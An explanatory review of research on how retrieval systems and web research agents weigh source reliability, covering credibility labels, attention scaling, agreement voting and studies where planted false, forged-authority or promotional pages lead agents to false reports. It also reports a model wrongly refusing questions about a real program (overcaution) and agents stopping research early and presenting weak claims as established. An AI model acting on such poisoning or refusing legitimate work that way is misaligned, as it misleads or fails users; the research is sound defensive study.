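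Some conflicts will remain, such as the one between the drug list and the pharmacist's note about the stronger vials. A filter that admits only the list would hide the note. The hospital could instead let recent safety notices through and put a line above every passage with its title, status and date. This line is much shorter than the descriptions in CONFACT, and it shows both the model and the nurse that the note is newer than the list.

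## Can a model be trained or steered to weigh sources by reliability?

A status line above a passage helps only if the model takes it into account. Developers can train a model to do this, or they can adjust how much attention it gives each document. Both approaches need someone to supply reliability labels. Other methods estimate reliability from how much sources agree, which works well when the sources are independent but can fail badly when they copy one another.

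### Training a model to use credibility labels

In ordinary RAG, a model writes an answer y from the question x and the retrieved documents D:

y = LM([x, D])

The square brackets mean that a program joins the texts into one prompt. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, put a credibility level c in front of each document d:

y = LM([x, {[c₁, d₁], …, [cₙ, dₙ]}])

Each text's credibility level is given as a short phrase, such as "High credibility of text", so the prompt hardly changes. But without training, the models the researchers tried, including the 2023 version of ChatGPT, made little use of the levels. The researchers trained models to use them and call this behaviour credibility-aware generation.

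To make training data, the researchers took existing sets of questions and documents and split some of the documents into sentences. A retriever scored how closely each document or sentence matched the question, and these scores were used to label it as high, medium or low credibility. GPT-3.5 then received the question, the labelled texts and the correct answer, and wrote an explanation of how the evidence and its credibility led to that answer. These explanations replaced the original short answers in about 15,000 training examples. The researchers trained two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B to reproduce the explanations.

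The training labels therefore measured relevance, not reliability. For testing, the researchers combined relevance R, age T and the source's reliability S, with 1 as low and 3 as high:

credibility = min(max(R − ⌊T/threshold⌋, 1), S)

An article loses one level for each full period it is out of date. The period ranges from a week to six months, depending on the question. An article can never rank above its source, so a current, highly relevant article from a poor source still gets a 1.

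The hardest test used four-option multiple-choice questions about news, and language models had written three of every four articles to support a wrong option. Llama 2 7B answered 18% correctly without labels, 21% with labels, and 44% after training with labels and explanations. Guessing would give 25%, so the fake articles presumably misled the untrained model. A version trained on the same questions without labels or explanations reached about 40% when it received labels at test time, so most of the gain on this test came from ordinary practice at answering from documents. Training with labels and explanations mattered more for questions about recent events, where it gave 83%, compared with 59% for the version trained without them.

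The trained model is less accurate when the labels are wrong. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several documents, the 7B model scored 34% with the retriever's labels and 63% with labels that marked exactly the documents containing the evidence. Across three sets of questions, these perfect labels raised the score by an average of 14 points, though they also give away part of the answer by pointing to the right documents. Pan and colleagues didn't test a false article with a high label, but a model that has learned to follow labels would probably repeat its claims.

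They also suggest labelling documents by how well they match a user's interests, for example to recommend holiday destinations. This is harmless for holidays, but it shows that the model follows whatever the label measures. A deployer using this method has to control who writes the labels and shouldn't accept labels from the documents themselves.

### Turning down attention to weak documents

A language model processes a prompt partly through attention heads, components that determine how much each earlier token affects the current one. Each head gives the tokens attention weights that add up to 1. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, reduce these weights for documents with low credibility scores, which requires no training. They first put the scores s on a scale from 0 to 1:

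(s − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

They then multiply each token's attention weight by its document's result and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

If three documents score 9, 8 and 7 out of 10, their multipliers are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the altered heads give no attention to the third document, even though 7 is a decent score. When only two documents conflict, the lower-scoring one always gets 0, however small the gap. If both have the same score, the formula divides by zero, so ties need a separate rule.

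Altering every head does harm, so the researchers look for the heads that most influence false answers. They give the model a question with several good documents and a false one, and record the probability of the false answer, P₀. They then make a single head ignore the false document and record the new probability, P₁. The head's influence is P₀ − P₁, averaged over 100 questions. They rank the heads by influence and use another 100 questions to decide how many of the top ones to alter. Most of Llama 3 8B's 1,024 heads had almost no influence on the false answers.

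These are the shares of questions that Llama 3 8B answered exactly right on two common question sets:

| Documents and method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Four good documents | 33.1% | 64.3% |
| One false document added | 16.0% | 36.8% |
| GPT-3.5's scores shown in the prompt | 24.2% | 49.5% |
| Documents with low GPT-3.5 scores deleted | 26.6% | 57.7% |
| CrAM with GPT-3.5's scores | 30.7% | 62.2% |
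| CrAM with perfect scores | 36.9% | 64.4% |

With perfect scores, using CrAM beat putting the same scores in the prompt by 7 to 37 points across three models. But anyone with perfect scores could delete the false document, leaving the four good ones used in the first row. CrAM did about as well as using only those four on TriviaQA and slightly better on Natural Questions. The researchers think it sometimes did better because the false documents often named the right answer to deny it, as in "not Roentgen, but Einstein".

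CrAM is more useful when the scores are imperfect, because deletion can then remove good documents entirely. With GPT-3.5's scores, CrAM beat deletion by 1.4 to 4.5 points. Each test had 1,000 questions, so the smaller leads could be due to chance.

CrAM has to alter the model while it runs, so with closed models such as GPT-6 Sol, only the developers can use it. It may also make disagreements harder to report, since a model that barely attends to a document can't easily explain why it rejected that document. The researchers didn't test this, because they measured only whether the answer was right.

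### Estimating reliability from many questions

When nobody has labelled the sources, a system can use the agreement-based estimate of Hwang and colleagues, called Reliability-Aware RAG or RA-RAG. A model answers each test question separately from each source's documents, or says that it doesn't know. Another program groups answers that mean the same thing. The estimate then proceeds as follows:

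1. Give every source a vote of v = 1.
2. For each question, choose the answer with the most weighted votes.
3. For each source, compute w, the share of its answers that matched the winning ones. Questions it couldn't answer don't count.
4. Set v = N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources, and repeat from step 2 until the votes settle.

A source that matches the winning answer one time in N has a weight of zero, and one that matches less often has a negative weight. This weight stays finite when a source has a perfect record, whereas log(p/(1 − p)) becomes infinite.

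Suppose the sources are a county archive, a newspaper and a local history website, and the archive is right every time:

| Question | Archive | Newspaper | Website | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did the bridge open? | 1827 | 1827 | 1821 | 1827 |
| When was the town hall built? | 1864 | 1864 | 1869 | 1864 |
| When did the station open? | 1851 | 1853 | 1851 | 1851 |
| When did the mill burn down? | 1902 | 1902 | 1912 | 1902 |

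The archive matches the winner four times out of four, the newspaper three times and the website once. Their new votes are 3 × 1 − 1 = 2, 3 × 0.75 − 1 = 1.25 and 3 × 0.25 − 1 = −0.25. Another round of voting produces the same winners, so the estimate no longer changes.

Now somebody asks when the library opened. The archive gives 1890, and the other two sources give 1880. A simple majority vote would produce 1880, but the weighted vote produces 1890, by 2 to 1.

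If the newspaper had copied all its dates from the website, the two would have outvoted the archive on the bridge, the town hall and the mill. The archive would have matched the winning date on only one of the four questions, giving it a vote of −0.25, while the newspaper and the website would each have had a vote of 2. The library's date would then be 1880, by 4 to −0.25. Repeating the calculation would not change the result, and neither would adding more questions of the same kind, because the newspaper and the website would agree on those too.

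Hwang and colleagues didn't test copying between sources. They generated each artificial source independently and picked each false answer at random from nine options. Two false answers therefore matched only about one time in nine, while correct answers always matched.

This probably explains the method's strongest result. With nine sources, seven of them right only 10% of the time, RA-RAG answered 55.8% of the Natural Questions test correctly, compared with 32.7% for a simple majority vote and 29.4% for ordinary RAG. A version given the true reliabilities did no better than RA-RAG. If the seven bad sources had given the same wrong answers, they would have won most of the votes. With only one bad source, RA-RAG and a simple majority vote did about equally well.

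The filter that rejects unsupported answers helps keep a source from getting credit for knowledge it doesn't contain, since the model may answer from memory when the source has nothing relevant. In a test with four bad sources that covered few questions, removing the filter lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 49.0%.

For a more realistic test, the researchers took claims by two politicians that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. They asked GPT-4o mini whether each claim was true, using 20 results from Google News. It classified 17.5% of one politician's claims and 53.9% of the other's as true, compared with 16.5% and 60.6% by PolitiFact's ratings. These are good estimates, but the search results may have included fact-checks of the same claims. The researchers acknowledge that estimating the reliability of an obscure site on a specialised subject would be harder. They also warn that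 somebody could hack a source after it has been rated reliable and still benefit from its high weight.

A deployer can reduce the copying problem by checking sources against some answers it already knows. In the example, the town's building records could confirm when the town hall was built, and the error would count against both the website and the newspaper that copied it. Agreement between sources can then supplement these checks instead of replacing them.

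### Judging documents by their similarity

RA-RAG needs many questions per source, but a system may retrieve a page from a website it has never seen before. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, estimate credibility from the documents retrieved for a single question. The method assumes an ideal true document that nobody can see, and uses the documents' embeddings (numbers that reflect their meaning) to estimate how far each real one is from it. For documents i, j and k, with squared distances δ between them, the estimate for document i is

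½ × (δᵢⱼ + δᵢₖ − δⱼₖ)

A document's credibility score is 1 divided by its estimated distance from the truth. If two documents are 4 apart and both are 10 from a third, their estimated distances from the truth are 2, 2 and 8, so the third document's score is a quarter of each of the others'.

Copying breaks this formula even more directly than it breaks RA-RAG. The distance between two exact copies is 0, so in a set of three documents, each copy's estimated distance from the truth is also 0 and its credibility is infinite. The method could also score two versions of a drug list highly without detecting that one dose differs.

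A system can use the scores to adjust attention, as CrAM does, or put them in the prompt. In the prompt version, several embedding models each produce a set of scores, the language model answers once with each set, and the system chooses the answer most similar to the others. This version works with closed models but requires several calls to the language model per question.

The results are mixed. The prompt version raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by about 2 to 7 points on four sets of short-answer questions. On the larger Mistral Nemo, an existing method that has the model reason about each document's relevance did better than both versions of CrEst on all four sets. Gemma 7B's accuracy rose from 43% to 74% on Natural Questions but fell from 27% to 23% on HotpotQA. These tests mostly required the model to separate documents that contained the answer from those that didn't, which is easier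 than separating true answers from false ones.

Adila and colleagues accept that the method can fail when more than half of the retrieved documents are unreliable, though they consider such cases rare. That may be true of ordinary searches, but it is a poor assumption for a data void, where most of the available pages may come from one propaganda network.

### Turning disagreement into uncertainty

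Instead of estimating which source is better, a system can measure how seriously the sources disagree and answer accordingly. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, have a small model read each passage, extract its answer and give a score for the strength of the evidence. If there are M possible answers and the passage has a total evidence score of E, all for one answer, the system assigns

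belief in that answer = E/(E + M)

uncertainty = M/(E + M)

An irrelevant passage has an evidence score near 0, so nearly all its weight goes to uncertainty.

Suppose a hospital's drug list gives a maximum dose of 40 mg and its wiki gives 60 mg, each with an evidence score of 8. With two possible answers, each passage has a belief of 0.8 in its own dose and an uncertainty of 0.2. The conflict K between them is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and their shared uncertainty h is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The system moves part of the conflict into the combined uncertainty:

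U = h + λK

With λ = 0.6, the value the researchers chose, the uncertainty U is 0.42, and the rest is divided equally between the two doses. The system answers directly if U is below 0.35, abstains if U is 0.65 or more, and explains the disagreement for values in between, so here it would tell the nurse that the documents differ. The classical formula, Dempster's rule, discards the conflict and scales up what remains, so it would give an uncertainty of only 0.11 even though the two doses are tied.

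The order of the passages also affects the result. Suppose another passage supports 40 mg just as strongly. If the wiki comes first or second, the final uncertainty is 0.22 and the system answers 40 mg. If the wiki comes last, the uncertainty is 0.47 and the system reports the disagreement. The ranking shouldn't determine whether a nurse learns about a conflicting page.

The researchers tested the method on ambiguous questions from CRAG, a benchmark for RAG systems, with Llama 3 70B writing the answers. Unsupported or contradicted claims appeared in 34.8% of answers, compared with 45.3% for Corrective RAG, an existing method that checks retrieval quality. The share of answers that properly acknowledged a conflict rose from 35.2% to 51.2%. The system also abstained more often, in 39% of cases instead of 25%. On MuSiQue, where the documents don't conflict, it abstained in only 5% of cases,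 so the extra abstentions seem reasonably well targeted.

But a model can score well on the measure of conflict handling by describing a disagreement without settling it. That is appropriate for disputed research but not when one page is a hoax. Hossain and colleagues treat all passages as equally reliable and suggest adding source credibility in future work. One simple way would be to multiply a passage's belief by its source's reliability and move the remainder to uncertainty. If the hospital halved the wiki's belief from 0.8 to 0.4, the uncertainty after combining it with the drug list would fall to 0.31, and the system would answer 40 mg.

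### Training a model to judge the evidence before answering

*From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a fixed sequence of notes before its answer. The model marks each document as supporting an answer, partly supporting one or irrelevant, and records a key fact and a rough source-quality label. It then assigns the set of documents to one of the five conflict types from CONFLICTS, and either writes an answer with citations or refuses if the evidence is insufficient.

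A panel of language models wrote the notes for 943 training and validation examples. Reviewers checked a sample of 100 of the panel's document judgements and agreed with 92%. The researchers trained four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 736 other questions, of which 128 had too little evidence for an answer.

They scored the answers with CATS, the Conflict-Aware Trust Score, which has four separate parts. Refusal F1 measures whether the model refuses the right questions. Behaviour adherence measures whether the answer suits the type of conflict. Factual grounding is the share of claims that a document supports and the answer cites. Single-truth recall measures how often the model adopts the correct answer when there is only one. These are the scores of Qwen2.5 7B with a detailed prompt of 1,965 words and a minimal one of 40:

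| Part of CATS | Detailed prompt, untrained | Detailed prompt, trained | Minimal prompt, untrained | Minimal prompt, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal F1 | 0.429 | 0.911 | 0.031 | 0.881 |
| Behaviour adherence | 0.811 | 0.780 | 0.737 | 0.768 |
| Factual grounding | 0.617 | 0.838 | 0.031 | 0.837 |
| Single-truth recall | 0.561 | 0.687 | 0.757 | 0.686 |

The training greatly improved decisions about when to answer. The trained models had refusal F1 scores of at least 0.826, compared with at most 0.429 for the untrained models with any prompt. The trained models still refused 1% to 12% of answerable questions. Some of the gain in grounding comes from citation formatting, because uncited claims score nothing and the minimal prompt doesn't describe how to cite.

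Of the four metrics, single-truth recall comes closest to measuring whether a model chooses the right source. It rose in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, about what would be expected by chance. After training, Qwen's score rose with the detailed prompt but fell with the minimal one. So the training taught models to detect when the evidence was insufficient, but it didn't reliably help them find the truth among conflicting documents.

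The design of the notes may explain this. A document can clearly support an answer and still be wrong. The source-quality label comes only from the web address, and Mishra and colleagues say it is "not a credibility ranking of publishers". Misinformation also accounted for only 20 of the 943 training and validation examples, so the models had little chance to learn how to handle it.

The researchers also trained two of the models on the same questions without the notes. With the minimal prompt, these versions did worse on every measure, which suggests that writing the notes helps. The notes make outputs about ten times longer, but they also let an engineer see whether the model misread a document or misjudged the conflict, if they reflect how the model reached its answer.

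### Which method fits which system?

| Method | Who supplies the trust signal? | Must the model's weights be open? | What breaks it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility-aware generation | Whoever labels the documents | Yes, or the developer must offer training | Wrong or forged labels |
| CrAM | A person or program that scores documents | Yes, whenever it answers | Wrong scores; small gaps in score silence a document |
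| RA-RAG | Agreement between sources over many questions | No | Copying, coordinated lies, a source that changes |
| CrEst | Similarity between the retrieved documents | Only for the attention version | Copies, or a mostly unreliable set |
| EvidentialRAG | Nobody; a small model scores evidence, not sources | No | Conflicts that need a winner; copies count as separate evidence |
| Trace-augmented reasoning | Mostly nobody; the notes judge support, with a rough label from the web address | Yes, or the developer must offer training | Well-supported falsehoods |

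A hospital that already knows which documents are official could use credibility-aware generation to make a small open model follow its labels. A system that searches the open web usually lacks such labels, so it has more reason to estimate reliability. It also encounters far more copied claims, which it should trace to their origin before counting how many sources agree. Training a model to ignore repetition can't replace this step, because agreement between independent sources should still count.

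Nearly all these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, which often ignored labels unless researchers trained or altered the models. Some newer models, such as GPT-6 Sol, already weigh sources by their track record, so a deployer should test whether a plain label works before changing the model.

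## What happens when an agent does its own research on the open web?

A research agent, such as Gemini Deep Research, plans, searches and reads over many steps and then writes a report. The pipelines discussed so far mostly search once and pass the results to a model, but a research agent chooses its own sources, and what it reads affects what it searches for next. It also reads more than fits in its context window, so it condenses pages into notes and writes from those, and the notes may not show where a claim came from.

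### How a claim loses its source

*Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a design in which separate agents extract snippets from documents, merge them and write the report. Each snippet carries its document's identifier, which the writing agent turns into a bibliography entry. If one agent drops the identifier, later agents can't check whether a claim came from a ministry or a forum.

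In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how often such mistakes occur in three leading open systems. They sampled sentences from each agent's output and compared them with the input that agent had received. A sentence counted as a mistake, even if it was true, when the input didn't support it or its citations were missing or incomplete.

Agents that handled one document at a time made few mistakes. In MS-Agent, 0.9% of sentences in single-document summaries contained a mistake. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the rate was 3.8% for snippets copied from one document but 62.0% for summaries of all the search results. AI-Q's main agent, which assembles the report, introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final text, and roughly 31% of those were unsupported content rather than citation problems. The automatic labels matched human ones for 76% of a sample, so these rates are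 approximate. Telling the main agent not to use uncited information, and giving it source snippets instead of another agent's notes, raised the share of properly supported claims by about 5 percentage points.

Citing a summary can also hide the problem. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) tested a small model that answered questions from machine-written summaries and cited them. The citations scored 0.86 out of 1 for precision when checked against the summaries and 0.12 against the original passages. One small model both searched for the matching passages and scored them, so the true gap could be quite different. When the system selected original sentences instead of summarising, the two scores were the same.

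When an agent works from a summary of what it has read, its judgement of a source can be lost along with the source's name. For *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) wrote 100 sets of pages in which every page repeats a claim that goes back to one weak source, such as an anonymous guess. When they asked GPT-4o about the sources directly, it recognised the problem in 97 sets. But when it answered from its own summary, without the pages, it presented the claim as established in 76 sets. Attaching its own verdict on the sources to the summary reduced this to 3.

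The research agent in *MuninAI* (2026) keeps structured records instead of free-text notes. Each record belongs to a numbered sub-question, so a program can compare the values and flag any that differ. The agent writes section by section, so two papers with contradictory figures might otherwise never appear in the same prompt. The citations also record whether the agent read the full text, the abstract or only a search snippet.

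### How one false document can decide a report

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would adopt a false conclusion from a credible-looking document. For each of 100 research tasks, a language model invented a false conclusion with precise figures and wrote documents supporting it. In a task about simulating catalysts, for example, the documents praised a nonexistent feature of a chemistry program and said that 92% of research groups in the field had adopted it.

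The researchers checked every false conclusion by hand. They kept a document only if five models with web search all classified it as misleading, which left 5,933 documents. They put some of these into the search results of two open frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. A report counted as adopting a false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion, not if it just mentioned or refuted it.

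Without the added documents, no report reached the false conclusion. With one added document, an average of 54.7% of reports did. Adding more made little difference, with averages of 61.0% for three documents and 58.3% for five. Moving the documents from the top of the search results to the bottom lowered that share by less than 2 percentage points.

An agent adopts a false conclusion only if it finds the document and then believes it, so

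adoption = share of tasks in which it finds a document × share of those in which it believes it

With Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker found the documents in 72% of tasks and accepted their claims in 76.4% of those, for an overall rate of 55%. DeerFlow's figures were 94% and 80.9%, for an overall rate of 76%. Most of WebThinker's advantage with this model came from finding the documents less often. With Qwen3.5, both frameworks found them in nearly every task, but WebThinker accepted their claims less often (51.0% against 61.9%). A more capable model wasn't reliably safer. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, the strongest of the three on a general index, had the highest adoption rate under WebThinker.

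Zhu and colleagues couldn't alter Gemini Deep Research's web search, so they supplied the documents as local files and left the search on. Gemini adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. A system might reasonably trust a file from its user more than a page it finds online, so these figures may not apply to web pages.

The zero error rate in the control condition leaves little doubt that the documents caused the errors. But some of the false conclusions concern things that don't exist, such as made-up software features, and reliable websites rarely publish pages saying that such things don't exist. In those tasks the agent was in a data void and may have found no conflict to resolve. The percentages also apply only when a false document is already available to the agent, and they don't measure how often that happens.

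### Why agents stop checking

Timing mattered far more than rank. Agents adopted the false documents' conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents appeared only in the first search, and in 44.2% when they could appear in later searches. When the documents arrived after the last search, just before writing, the figure was 85.5%. An agent that reads a false claim early may still find better evidence in its remaining searches. WebThinker adopted the false conclusion less often than DeerFlow when the documents came early (27.7% against 53.3%), but slightly more often when they came late (87.7% against 83.3%).

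An agent can also cut its own research short. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this with 100 questions whose answers no single document states. In one, the agent has to find the supplier that had a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent can reach the answer, Brindle Components, by combining a supplier directory, certificate dates and delivery records, or by using a separate set of payment and gate records. The researchers then added one trade-publication review that names a different supplier, and changed nothing else in the collection.

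| Model | Correct with records only | Correct with one false summary added | Switched to the false answer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

*As a share of the questions the model had answered correctly without the summary.

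For the four models that could do the task, one page with a false summary cut accuracy by 66 to 88 points. GPT-5.4 found at least one truthful record for every question, but when the false summary was available, it searched an average of 4.5 times instead of 7.1 and retrieved a complete set of records for 16 questions instead of 45. When the researchers put all the records directly into the prompt, it answered all 100 questions correctly without the false summary and 91 with it. So GPT-5.4 could usually recognize that the summary was wrong when it had the evidence, but it tended to stop searching too soon to collect that evidence. However, in two of the three search histories the researchers examined closely, it gave the false answer even after retrieving records that refuted it.

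A simple case of the researchers' model shows why small lapses add up. Suppose refuting the summary takes m more searches, and before each one the agent stops with probability s and accepts the summary. It then gives the false answer with probability

1 − (1 − s)^m

If an agent has a 20% chance of stopping before each search, and finding the refutation takes four searches, it will be wrong 59% of the time. Allowing it more searches doesn't help, because it stops before using them.

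Making the agent keep searching helps it avoid harmful answers. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 300 harmless requests, adding one unreliable page to the real search results for each. With a limit of nine searches, GPT-4.1 mini gave the harmful answer in 74% of cases when it chose when to stop and in 37% when it had to use all nine. It did so in 90.5% of cases in a design that searches only once and in 57.4% in a deep-research design. The safest combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 deciding for itself when to search, still gave the harmful answer in 4.6% of cases.

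These rates are high partly because Dong and colleagues kept only requests on which a small model, Qwen3-8B, had already failed. The models tested also date from 2025. The differences between types of bad page are more informative than the rates themselves. In the deep-research design, GPT-4.1 mini gave the harmful answer in 9.4% of cases when the page contained planted instructions and 77.2% when it contained misinformation, so learning to ignore a page's instructions evidently doesn't teach a model to doubt its claims.

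### Too much suspicion

An agent that distrusts everything would do well on most of these tests. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) measured reactions to poor sources more fully by replacing the search engine with a simulator. The simulator wrote one document for each search and separately controlled whether the source looked trustworthy, whether the text was relevant and whether it was true. Untrustworthy-looking pages had addresses from a list of misleading and fake websites. The study tested 12 systems on 400 questions under seven conditions, for a total of 33,600 runs.

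Several small open models barely reacted to a page's apparent trustworthiness. Search-R1 answered 78–80% of questions correctly whether all, half or none of its sources looked trustworthy. GPT-5 mini was more cautious when every source looked untrustworthy. At low reasoning effort, it abstained in 22.5% of runs, up from 14.0%. At high effort, it kept searching for better sources and used up its 100 searches in 62.7% of runs, up from 32.0%.

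But every page in this part of the test was true. Search-R1's indifference therefore did no harm, and GPT-5 mini's caution cost it correct answers. Rousseau and colleagues think caution still deserves credit, because an agent shouldn't have to rely on a source that looks unreliable. Their score gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the agent abstains or runs out of searches, it gets

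1 − T × R × F

where T, R and F are the shares of documents that looked trustworthy, were relevant and were true. If no source looked trustworthy, T is 0 and abstaining earns full marks. This seems fair in the simulator, where the agent had no reputable page to find. On the real web, it could often find one by searching a little longer.

False pages were harder to reject than irrelevant ones. SpiqaDR, a small model trained to search scientific papers, abstained in 38.0% of runs when every page was irrelevant but only 15.2% when every page was false. Systems that seemed to resist false pages mostly answered from memory. Given only false pages, GPT-5 mini at medium effort correctly answered 60% of the questions from HotpotQA, a set based on Wikipedia. Almost no system was right on newer questions that it couldn't answer from memory. The experiments varied only one property at a time, so they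 never set a dubious false page against a reputable true one. The results therefore don't show whether an agent can use a source's appearance to settle a conflict.

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 308 cases each, covering health, finance, law and consumer technology. In most cases, they replaced up to three of the ten search results with fabricated material promoting a product or service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed the promoted product, GPT-5.4 mini did so in 0.8% of these cases, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4%. The average across all 13 models was 13.4%.

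The researchers then asked the two most resistant models, Claude and GPT-5.4 mini, about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real program for running AI agents. With ordinary search results, Claude gave no useful answer to any of ten questions, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten sensibly. With fabricated pages in the results, Claude still refused every time, while GPT-5.4 mini recommended a non-existent add-on every time and gave the command to install it. Claude made no wrongful rejections in four milder versions of the questions, where the add-on would only read information, so it seems to have been reacting to the stakes as well as the sources.

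Neither model was good at telling real add-ons from invented ones. Claude mostly made what Tseng and Fogg call incredulity errors (disbelieving what is true), and GPT-5.4 mini made gullibility errors (believing what is false). A test that counted only successful manipulation would have ranked Claude first and left out its incredulity errors.

### Claimed and verified provenance

Mayo Clinic's name at the top of a page is only claimed provenance, because anyone can put it there. The provenance is verified once someone confirms that the clinic published the page, for example by finding it on the clinic's own website.

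Zhu and colleagues changed only the claim. A document's supposed authority came from its publisher's name, web address and type, and they instructed the model that wrote the documents to keep the quality equal at every level. In a separate comparison they kept the publisher's authority high and changed the style. These are the shares of reports that adopted the false conclusion, usually with three documents available:

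| How the document presented itself | Average of six open configurations | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High authority, as a research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium authority, as a research paper | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low authority, as a research paper | 46.2% | 8% |
| High authority, as a blog post | 53.0% | 41% |
| High authority, as a news article | 44.0% | 34% |
| High authority, as a social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

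Gemini largely disregarded documents from publishers of low standing, which is what people usually want. But the same sensitivity to a publisher's standing made it nearly seven times as likely to adopt a false conclusion when the publisher sounded important. Deferring more to authority helps a model resist openly weak sources, but it also lets a forger gain more by claiming authority.

Ignoring a publisher's authority wouldn't solve this. The open systems were less influenced by it and still adopted the false conclusion in 46.2% of reports when the publisher had low standing. A model that ignored publishers completely would also give a real hospital no more weight than a wellness blog.

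A forged document may mislead an agent as often by looking like an ordinary professional publication as by looking official. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer on 84.0% of the questions it could otherwise answer when the false claim came from a trade review, 82.7% when it came from an official audit report, and 54.3% when it came from an anonymous forum post. The forum post also hedged its claim, so its wording may explain part of the difference.

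Even a small share of forged pages makes a source's name much weaker evidence. Answers from the hospital group discussed earlier multiply the odds by 19 because 95% of them are right. If one in ten of the pages bearing its name is a forgery that always gives the wrong answer, a page with that name is right 85.5% of the time, and its answer multiplies the odds by only 5.9. If a quarter are forgeries, the figure is about 2.5, not much better than the wellness article's 1.5.

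Once the agent has confirmed that the hospital group published the page, the figure returns to 19. So an agent can give authority a lot of weight without rewarding forgers, as long as it gives that weight only to pages whose source it has verified. Until it has checked a page, it should treat the name on it as a reason to investigate and give the content little more weight than it would give an anonymous page.

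### What checking would take

The easiest check is the web address. An agent can find an institution's official website without following a link from the page in question, then compare the two addresses exactly, since impostors often imitate familiar names. Zhu and colleagues' invented publishers included an "MIT Quantum Simulation Center", which an agent could have looked for on MIT's own site before citing it.

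A genuine address shows which site hosts a page, but on a site with many contributors it doesn't show whether the author is reliable. *GEOHunter* (2026) describes promotional networks that publish on platforms AI search systems already trust, so they don't need websites of their own. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites earlier work in which user-generated content made up around 30% of the citations in AI answers to political questions.

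An agent that doesn't know a publisher can look it up. *Attacks by Content* (2025) recommends a second round of retrieval to gather evidence about the source. *MEDIAREF* (2026) provides a public store of such background checks, much like the publisher descriptions tested on CONFACT. This works for established outlets but not for very new sites, which have no record to find.

The next step is to trace the claim to its primary record, such as the program's official documentation for the imaginary software feature or the regulator's notice for a product recall. The rule that Zhu and colleagues used in their audit would suit an agent well. To conclude that something doesn't exist, they required either direct contradiction by an authoritative source or its absence from a record that should have listed it. A complete product manual would be such a record for a software feature. They didn't accept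 a failed web search as proof.

Agents need fairly specific instructions to check summaries against the underlying records. In one set of runs for *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 answered 12 of 100 questions correctly with the false summary present. Telling it to verify its answer against the evidence raised the number to 28. Warning it that some documents were summaries that stated an answer directly, and telling it to check them against the underlying records, raised the number to 67. The researchers knew what kind of false document they had planted, so 67 is close to a best case. Deployers can still use this advice, because checking summaries against records is sensible in any kind of research.

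The hardest check is whether sources confirm a claim independently. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) uses a strict definition, under which two claims are independent only if tracing them back to their original sources finds none in common. Some models can apply this idea. Jiao and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of page sets, and the two sets in each pair differed only in which pages cited which. GPT-5.5 called the claim established in 4 cases when the pages shared one origin and in 93 when they had two. GPT-4o called it established in all 100 cases either way. Real pages often don't cite their sources, which makes the tracing much less certain.

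An agent also can't tell from citations that one person wrote several pages that never mention each other. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the promoted product in 39% of cases when one fabricated source supported it, 55% with two different-looking sources and 77% with three. Repeating a single source made almost no difference. Gemini therefore handled repetition better than the small models that treated a second copy from the same account as extra support, but fabricated sources that seemed to agree could still mislead it. Three such pages could count as independent under the strict definition, because each appears to be an original source. The agent therefore has to verify who published each page before counting it as a separate source.

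The defences tested so far fall well short of this. Without any defence, the three models on DeerFlow adopted false conclusions in 60–76% of reports. Prompting them to treat claims as unverified until reliable evidence supported them lowered this to 37–57%. Having another agent check the finished report claim by claim instead gave 20–58%. Using both gave 15–62%, and for Intern-S1-Pro the combination was worse than either defence alone. A likely reason, Zhu and colleagues suggest, is that the checking agent searched the same collection and could find the same false documents again. A checker needs access to evidence that a forger can't easily add to, such as an official register.

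Filtering has a similar weakness. In the SafeSearch tests, GPT-4.1 mini, used as a detector, removed only 44% of the unreliable pages, though this roughly halved the rate of harmful answers. A reminder that some pages might be unreliable did little. As in the 120-question filtering test, the model recognized unreliable pages in a separate step but often trusted such pages when answering a user's question.

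The agent that writes the report also needs the results of any source check. Jiao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the origin of each claim and pass its verdict to four OpenAI models that never received the pages. The OpenAI models called none of 400 weakly sourced claims established and accepted all 384 well-supported ones. In another test, a weaker checker wrongly marked some claims as independently supported, and the writing models presented them as established in 159 of 164 cases. Deployers should therefore check claims with the best available model and audit its verdicts, even if a cheaper model writes the report.

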